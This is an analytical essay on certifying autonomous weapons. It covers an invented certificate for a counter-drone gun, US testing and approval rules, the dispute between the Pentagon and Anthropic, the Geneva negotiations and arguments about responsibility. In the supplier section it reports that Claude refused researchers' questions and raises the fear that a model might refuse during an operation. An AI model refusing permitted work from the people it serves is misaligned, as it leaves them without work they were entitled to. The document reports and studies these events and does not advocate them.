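The certificate below is invented. Its entry on records draws on a draft law that a U.S. Senate committee approved in June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets and would set up a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

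| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weapon | Depot gun, model 2, solid bullets, software version 4.1. The software does not learn in service. |
| Delegated decision | To fire on an aircraft without a person's approval of each burst |
| Targets | Attack drones flying towards the depot at more than 400 km/h. The guard must approve fire at anything slower. |
| Places | Ten named depots with one gun each, firing only into a marked sector above fields |
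| Conditions | Daylight, no rain, visibility above three kilometres, airspace closed to civilian flights |
| Physical limits | Stops that keep the barrel inside the sector; a magazine that holds 20 bursts; a circuit that cuts power if the radar fails |
| Checks before activation | The commander asks air traffic control and the rescue services about flights, confirms that the fields are empty, and switches the gun on for at most 12 hours. |
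| Supervision | One trained guard with an off switch and no other duties, who hands over every two hours |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent trials with harmless fast aircraft, without a wrongful engagement |
| Accepted risk | At most 0.3 expected wrongful engagements in six months at all ten depots together, counting attacks on friendly aircraft. The minister set this figure. |
| Records | Sensor data and the software's reasons for every attack, near miss and blocked shot |
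| People who answer | The commander for the checks; the chief tester for the evidence; the head of the certifying authority for the certificate; the minister for the accepted risk |
| Not covered | Attacks on people, vehicles or buildings; other sites; other software versions |
| Suspension | After a first wrongful engagement, or if the enemy's drones start to look like friendly aircraft |
| End | For a single gun, when it receives new software or moves to another site. For all ten, after a second wrongful engagement or six months after signature, whichever comes first. |

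The evidence entry is probably the most optimistic one. Few armies could fly 3,000 different fast aircraft past a gun, so most of the trials would have to use recordings from the same radar and camera. The limit of 1 in 1,000 would then hold only if the gun responds to a recording as it would to a real aircraft, and the chief tester should have to explain why that is likely.

The certificate covers only ten guns because many more would exceed the accepted risk. If the army wants 400, it needs either much better evidence or a minister willing to sign off on a much higher risk.

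### What should suspend or end it

A certificate should be easy to suspend and hard to restore. The guard, the commander and the certifying authority could each suspend the depot gun's certificate, but only the authority could restore it. People will hesitate to suspend it if that leaves the depot undefended, so the gun needs a fallback, such as having the guard approve every shot. It would then stop fewer fast drones, but still some.

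A software update should end the certificate for the guns that receive it. Tate and colleagues warn that a design change can undermine the arguments behind an existing licence, so engineers have to make the change and then license the result again. When an update fixes a security flaw, the old version is dangerous and the new one is untested. The guns could run the new version with the guard approving each shot until the tests are finished. An exemption for minor updates would be risky, because the developers who want to skip the tests would usually decide which updates are minor.

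In a new theatre of war, the gun operates around different weather, birds and aircraft. Even a short move can put it under a flight path, so the certificate names the depots.

New enemy tactics are harder to deal with because nobody announces them, so the army has to look for signs of them in the gun's results. Suppose trials with the chosen setting led it to expect the gun to miss 1 drone in 20, and the gun misses 4 of the next 20. If nothing had changed, the chance of a result at least that bad would be less than 2 per cent. The authority should then investigate, but it need not suspend the certificate, since missed drones don't show that the gun has become more dangerous to civilians. Automatic suspension would also reward the enemy for the new tactic. If the enemy instead starts to make its drones look like friendly aircraft, the authority should suspend the certificate at once, because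 its evidence about wrongful engagements no longer applies.

After a wrongful engagement, all ten guns should again need the guard's approval, since they share the same software. One incident doesn't show that the trials were misleading, because the chance of at least one in six months could have been as high as 23 per cent. The chance of two or more was at most about 3 per cent, so a second incident should end the certificate.

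The authority also has to count mistakes that did no harm. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the equipment that broadcasts a Boeing 787's position. Its developers had built a check for misaligned data packets into the routine that handled them, but nobody monitored the routine's performance, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Similarly, a gun whose monitor blocked a bad shot every day without recording it would seem to work properly until the monitor failed.

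The expiry date is for changes too gradual to trigger anything else, such as a slow increase in air traffic. Every six months, the people who want the gun to keep firing by itself must produce new evidence. During a war it will be tempting to renew the certificate without reading it, so renewal should depend on records from the previous six months, which the authority would have to examine before approving it.

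### Independence and staff

All this requires an authority that is in a position to refuse a certificate. The closest American example is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes as the independent authority on whether new weapons work before they reach the field. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. It lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

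GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025. The remaining officers took on more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They told GAO, Congress's auditor, that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The Senate's draft law would nevertheless give this office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two thirds, as Liang notes.

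Legal independence is of limited use if the head of the department that buys the weapons can remove most of the testers with a memorandum. A certifying authority would be safer if the legislature set its budget and its director served a fixed term. The authority would also need to be involved early. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon require testers' advice on how it plans to buy weapons. The Pentagon agreed but was still planning the change in March 2026.

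In the summer of 2026 the testing office also removed all its public reports from the website. A Pentagon official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Critics called the removal part of an effort to reduce oversight, and two members of Congress pointed out that published findings help get deficiencies fixed before they hurt soldiers. Both concerns apply to the depot gun. An enemy who read its certificate would learn to attack in fog. But the army could publish the accepted risk and the number of wrongful engagements without revealing much, and show the rest to a parliamentary committee.

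### Ten AI projects

The October 2026 GAO review gives a rare view of whether the Pentagon could keep weapons within the conditions it had set. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon was building. The projects included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles of responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

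Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The six principles come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow them. Six teams had found risks, which is probably a good sign, since a team that finds none may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying for certification, because without monitoring an army can't count wrongful engagements or notice a new enemy tactic, and most of the grounds for suspension would never be applied.

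The Pentagon also lacked people to help. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council where the armed services were supposed to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said they faced problems during that gap that more collaboration could have eased.

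GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including one to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. If the department can't identify its AI specialists, it will struggle to assign them to certificates.

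### May a supplier set conditions?

A company that makes part of a weapon may know its limits better than anyone else, and might want to impose conditions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this in 2026. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic objected to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally declared its products a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude them from its systems and from its contractors' work.

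Anthropic gives a technical reason for its limit on weapons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* quotes a spokesman as saying that today's most advanced AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The company has also argued in court that the Pentagon's position would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

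The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that forbids what it needs to do. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" The ban he describes is wider than the two uses in the original dispute. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* mentions that Anthropic had announced rules in October against using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, which may be why.

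The Pentagon also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

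The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label under one law was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, though she accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one, holding that a supplier's restrictions can be a supply chain risk even if the supplier means no harm (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

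These rulings concern what the Pentagon may do to a supplier under two procurement laws, so they don't settle who ought to set conditions. Under a certification scheme, Anthropic's claim about reliability would be evidence. The certifying authority should want to hear it from the people who built the model, and could test it for a particular use. Refusals would also be evidence, because a model that stops working at the wrong moment has failed, whatever the reason, and testers can measure how often this happens.

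The Pentagon has a good case that companies shouldn't have the last word on how a country defends itself, because they don't answer to voters and can change their terms at any time. But under the Pentagon's own demand, the only limits would be existing law and its internal policies, and in a June memorandum the president ordered it to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. Neither side proposed letting an independent authority decide what is permitted.

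A supplier's conditions also last only as long as the buyer has no other supplier to turn to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. If the officials are right, suppliers may also become less willing to warn the military about their products' faults.

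A certificate could keep the warnings without giving suppliers a veto. The law would require suppliers to disclose every limit they know of and protect them from punishment for doing so, while the authority would decide which uses to allow. The certificate would also lock the software version, so a supplier could not change a weapon's behaviour by sending an update. This would address one of the appeals court's concerns, that Anthropic could in theory influence its model through updates.

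## Approval rules in force and under negotiation

Armed forces already have to approve weapons before using them, and some of their procedures resemble the certificate invented for the depot gun. How closely a procedure resembles it depends on who decides, what evidence they consider, which use of the weapon they are deciding on, and whether they can refuse approval.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This determination, called a weapons review, is required for purchases too, so a country that imports the depot gun must review it even if the exporter has already done so.

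Article 36 binds only the protocol's more than 170 parties, which include Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. American forces still review weapons under their own rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a legal review whenever they acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

The treaty lets each state decide who conducts the review and what evidence they need. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. A ministry would find it awkward to field a weapon that its own lawyers had called illegal, but no outside body checks their work.

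States don't have to publish the results of their weapons reviews, and few do. A published review, like a certificate, could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. Manufacturers also treat their software as a trade secret. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, included caveats about secrecy in its provisions on weapons reviews. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it keeps outsiders from learning how thorough the reviews are or how often a weapon fails one.

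Reviews work best for weapons that behave much the same wherever soldiers use them. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can check whether its bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it accurately. The soldier decides what to do when a school bus drives past, so the lawyer doesn't have to consider that. The depot gun makes part of that decision itself, so its reviewer has to consider what it would do, which depends on the surroundings. The same gun running the same software may be lawful to fire over empty fields but not beside a busy road.

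A lawyer can't answer such questions from a technical description of the gun. If medical helicopters fly near the depot, the lawyer needs to know how often the gun selects them as targets, at what speeds and in what weather. Only tests can show this, and the review may take place before anyone has run them. A country that imports the gun may never see the results unless it demands them in the contract. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing to Geneva delegates on a report by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The report treats procurement as the stage when states carry out both legal reviews and technical assurance.

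Reviewers could make their findings conditional. For example, they might find the gun lawful against fast drones, in daylight, over closed fields, and make no finding about other uses. A conditional finding would describe an operating envelope, which is a large part of a certificate, but it would not cap the number of wrongful engagements, because the law contains no such figure. Lawyers would also have to review the weapon again whenever its software changed. UNIDIR, a UN research institute, has prepared a field manual that could help reviewers, with scenarios from land, sea and air warfare and legal questions about each.

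### What the American directive requires

The American directive goes further than Article 36 because it requires tests as well as a legal opinion. Its central standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government considers "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon, type of warfare and even function within one weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

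By this standard, the depot's commander may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the sector and switching on the gun in the morning. A soldier who approved every burst would exercise more judgement, but the directive doesn't state that more judgement is more appropriate. The standard gives reviewers a good question but no clear threshold for failing a weapon.

The directive includes a process for approving weapons that work without an operator in the loop, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

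Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes engagements within the intended time and area. After the first operational tests, the forces must keep collecting data and test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, the testing office can order further tests in that state.

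The directive contains no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so someone is supposed to produce figures. It also ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that can do little damage could therefore pass with weaker evidence, which is close to the idea of certifying weapons for decisions that can do only limited damage.

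An unintended engagement differs slightly from a wrongful one, because it depends on what commanders and operators intended to attack. Suppose the commander tells the gun to fire on small drones flying towards the depot, and it shoots down the television crew's quadcopter. The quadcopter fits the description, so the army could argue that the engagement was intended, although the target was unlawful. Such cases should count as errors in certification, because otherwise a careless description of the targets would make the gun's record look better.

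Autonomous weapons that aren't exempt also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is needed before the forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At this stage the officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, that operators can understand its controls, and that somebody will monitor changes in its use and surroundings. They also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly and that lawyers have finished their review.

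An approved weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. Any software update ends the depot gun's certificate, whereas under the directive somebody first has to decide whether the update is substantial. If the service that owns a weapon asks, a working group can advise on whether the weapon needs approval.

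For the weapons it covers, the senior review comes fairly close to certification, since named officials examine evidence about a particular use and can refuse approval. Its main weakness is a lack of independence, because all the officials belong to the department that wants the weapon. The testing office sends a representative to the working group but has no say in the final decision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

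Congress has added some outside scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, and the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements help Congress ask questions but don't give it a vote on individual weapons.

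### Weapons that skip the senior review

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still need tests and a legal review. The table shows how the exemptions would probably apply to the depot gun and a few other weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depot gun that can fire only at drones a soldier has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous. |
| Depot gun that fires by itself while a guard can stop it in time | No | It is a supervised defence of a staffed site against objects. |
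| The same gun with nobody watching | Yes | It is unsupervised. |
| Jammer that chooses by itself which drones to disrupt | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are objects. |
| Drones that search an area for tanks | Yes | They are not a local defence, and no operator selects the tanks. |
| Depot gun set to fire at people at a checkpoint | Yes | People are not "materiel", the directive's word for equipment. |

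The exemption for supervised defence covers weapons that protect staffed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It also covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The case for it is that such defences must react within seconds and that forces have long experience with them. A weapon qualifies only if an operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, though not necessarily before the first shot. If one mistaken burst is acceptable, an operator who can prevent a second may be enough. Whoever claims the exemption therefore has to judge how much damage is acceptable, and the senior officials may never see that judgement. However, the directive calls for a written record of why each exemption applies.

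A defensive task doesn't guarantee limited damage. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode, with operators watching, would seem to qualify for the exemption, but Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption depends on the kind of task, while a cap on damage would depend on the size of the missile and who else is flying nearby.

The exemption for jammers and similar weapons is wider still, because nobody has to supervise them. They need only comply with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons and target objects. Those objects could include a drone carrying blood to a clinic, or one that may fall on a crowd when it loses its radio link. Yet an unsupervised gun in an empty desert would need the full senior review, even if only enemy drones ever came near it. If the aim is to save the closest scrutiny for weapons that can do serious damage, the exemptions should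 depend on the worst plausible outcome as well as the type of force.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. As of late November, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, but the Pentagon may have replaced it without announcing the change.

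The memorandum could lead to either looser or tighter rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for making the most advanced AI models widely available. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders officials to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance outside its intended operating conditions. Robustness would give the depot gun a useful safety margin if fog came in before the guard could switch it off, but would be a poor reason to leave the gun on.

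A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rushed rewrite could lead to accidents involving American troops, allies or civilians. He pointed out that a host country might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which gives enemies a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. This is a good argument for adversarial testing, because those enemies would look for harmless objects that the weapon mistakes for targets.

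Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability and that the current text could accommodate new technology. Armies have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, but Patriot's history shows that they may still field one with known faults when they need it badly. Horowitz also wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law, which would give some protection if his trust was misplaced.

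### A doctrine for faster targeting

By April 2026 the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new version, and its report, carried by NDTV, describes a planned shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. The doctrine also says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

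The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of attacks in their area. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. It has no procedure for approving or refusing a weapon, so it isn't a form of certification. It matters here mainly because it gives the forces a reason to ask for more approvals.

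### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of autumn 2026 covers both autonomous and non-autonomous weapons and jammers that stop drones, so an American depot gun would fall under it. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to a Pentagon release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. They should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable cases, and grant interim, conditional or time-bound approvals if testing supports a finding of "low or manageable" risk.

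A cautious authority should want to give a new weapon a conditional approval with an expiry date. Such an approval could, for example, let the depot gun fire by itself on clear days for three months. Reusing test data also makes sense if the new site is enough like the old one. The memorandum exempts a weapon from a second safety review only if the system, configuration and use are the same and no material change creates a new risk. A flight path over the depot gun should count as such a change.

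Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. That can be enough time to read a set of test results, but lawyers under pressure may settle for less information. If an authority hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office. At the depot, 3,000 trials would take about a month, so an authority that insisted on new trials would probably miss the deadline.

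The memorandum also makes refusing harder than approving. Anyone who denies a request must write down the reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an instruction to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Officials should have to record what they expect from approving a weapon as well as from refusing it, because a gun that fires on a rescue helicopter and an undefended depot are both real risks.

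The corrected copy, dated 5 November, changes little of this. It removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to give legal help, and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy's assistance, so it is less clear who would coordinate the review. The Pentagon gave Vincent no immediate explanation.

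According to the release, the memorandum doesn't change existing policies on the operational use of these weapons, so the directive's testing duties presumably still apply. But a supervised depot gun would already be exempt from the senior review, and it could now get an interim approval based partly on another depot's tests. Such an approval could be a sensible first step towards a certificate, provided that officials don't suffer for refusing to extend it.

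### What Congress might require

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would put the existing review process into law, making it harder to change than it is under a directive, which the secretary can rewrite. Liang reports that the bill would also require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. This part of the bill seems stricter than the directive, under which officials can approve a weapon that nobody supervises. At the depot, the fail-safe could be a switch that makes the gun wait for the guard's approval before each burst.

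The defense bill would make it harder to abolish the review. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the measure would effectively override the president's order by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill, but that probably overstates its effect, because the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill repeats the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists features that a weapon must have, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't spell out what that judgment would look like. The bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

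The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more of the details. The Pentagon would still write most of the rules for approving the weapons it buys. Both versions are committee drafts from June 2026, and Congress may have changed these provisions since.

### The text agreed in Geneva

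States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. On 4 September 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

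The group's chair summarised the agreed text a few days later, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them, and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with that law. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

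A July draft gives more detail on what states had been considering. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required testing in realistic and variable environments, and required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. These provisions resemble the premises about bounds and tests, but the experts may have changed them before the vote. UNODA lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

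The July draft had already dropped an important limit from earlier versions, which restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted to restore this limit and ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them. Neither limit would affect the depot gun much, since attack drones have nobody on board, but both would stop an army from certifying the gun for the checkpoint.

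The campaign Stop Killer Robots warned delegates about relying on "realistic simulations" in testing. A treaty could meet this concern by accepting simulated evidence only if testers check it against range trials of the same weapon, as the Pentagon's guidance recommends.

The March 2026 draft stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the principle but argued that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control. The principle does not specify which of the people involved should answer for a particular mistake, whereas a certificate would name them beforehand.

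Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft at that time required human judgement and control but didn't clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. This matters for any approval rule because an army with a duty to control a weapon may respond by adding a screen and an off switch, whereas a prohibition would force it to reject the weapon if those additions made no real difference.

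Even a binding version of such a text would not establish certification unless the states added to it. It would require each state to test its weapons, but the chair mentioned neither a pass mark nor an authority that could refuse approval. Each state would apparently judge its own evidence, as it does in a weapons review.

### The mandate of 21 November

In November the convention's parties had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria had argued in September that another round of talks without a negotiating mandate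 would settle none of the remaining disputes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) thought one year of negotiations would be enough.

Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia accepts that humans must control the weapons, but wants each state to choose how. It also claims that the weapons can reduce the harm done in war. Some may well do so, but other states cannot check this if each state chooses its own form of control and keeps its test results secret.

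The United States also opposes a binding instrument. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It has preferred voluntary commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI that 58 states had endorsed a year later. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Although good faith is a fair standard for judging a commander, it is a weak one for approving a weapon, because the commander may sincerely but wrongly believe that a gun recognises helicopters.

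The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts have two years and will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly in October to negotiate an instrument. That majority has little effect in Geneva, where one objection can block agreement.

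Until the experts finish, any certification scheme will have to be national. The positions of Russia and the United States allow either to set one up, since both leave the methods of control to each state. The experts could include certification in their instrument by requiring every party to name an authority, give it the power to refuse certification, and report how many weapons it had approved and rejected. Other states would still struggle to verify the reports, because inspectors can't tell which software version a gun runs by looking at it, and an army could install a different version after they left.

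## Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

The depot gun's certificate names the people who answer for it, from the commander to the minister. But an army could name anyone, so it must also be fair to hold these people responsible, and some philosophers argue that with autonomous weapons it can't be.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a parked delivery van's brake cable snaps, and the van rolls down a hill and crushes a fence. The driver helped cause the damage by parking there, but she isn't blameworthy, because she put the brake on and had no reason to doubt the cable. The company's manager is answerable, meaning that he owes the fence's owner an explanation of what happened and why he thought the van was safe. The company owes the owner the cost of repairing the fence, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

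An operator can also have a duty without the power to carry it out. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) call the duties that come with a job "role responsibility" and point out that this responsibility may not match a person's actual influence on events. A guard whose job is to stop the depot gun's mistakes has role responsibility for all of them, including those that happen too fast to stop.

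People can take on some of these responsibilities by agreement. The manager became answerable for the van by accepting his job. Blame instead depends on what a person did, knew and could control.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software detects the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when AI controls the aircraft.

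1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow supports the first premise partly by appealing to respect. He argues that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He adds that if nobody were responsible, there would be nobody to prosecute for war crimes.

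These reasons support different kinds of responsibility. Someone who is answerable for a death can explain it to the relatives, whether or not anyone is to blame. Prosecution normally requires someone to blame, but it is called for only when there was a crime. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for a death. He objects to weapons that by their nature make this the typical result. The first premise is plausible if it requires someone to be answerable for every death and someone to be to blame for every crime. Requiring someone to be to blame for every death would also rule out artillery.

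### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow would blame negligent programmers. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

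The depot gun's software doesn't learn in service, so the comparison with children hardly applies. Its engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes, even though they can't predict each one. The point about warnings supports certification, because the engineers' responsibility can pass to the commander and the minister only if the engineers disclosed what they knew.

The premise about the commander is crucial. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk when giving the order. He thinks this reasoning fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence its actions without determining them, and punishing the commander would mean punishing one agent for another's choice.

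The depot gun doesn't seem to be such an agent, because it applies a description that people wrote and can't decide to defend something else. Its commander knows from the tests how high its error rate could be, which may be more than an artillery officer knows about the people near a target. Sparrow concludes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons, and his examples included a cruise missile that could choose a target on arrival. So his argument doesn't rule out the gun, though it may rule out a system that revises its own goals.

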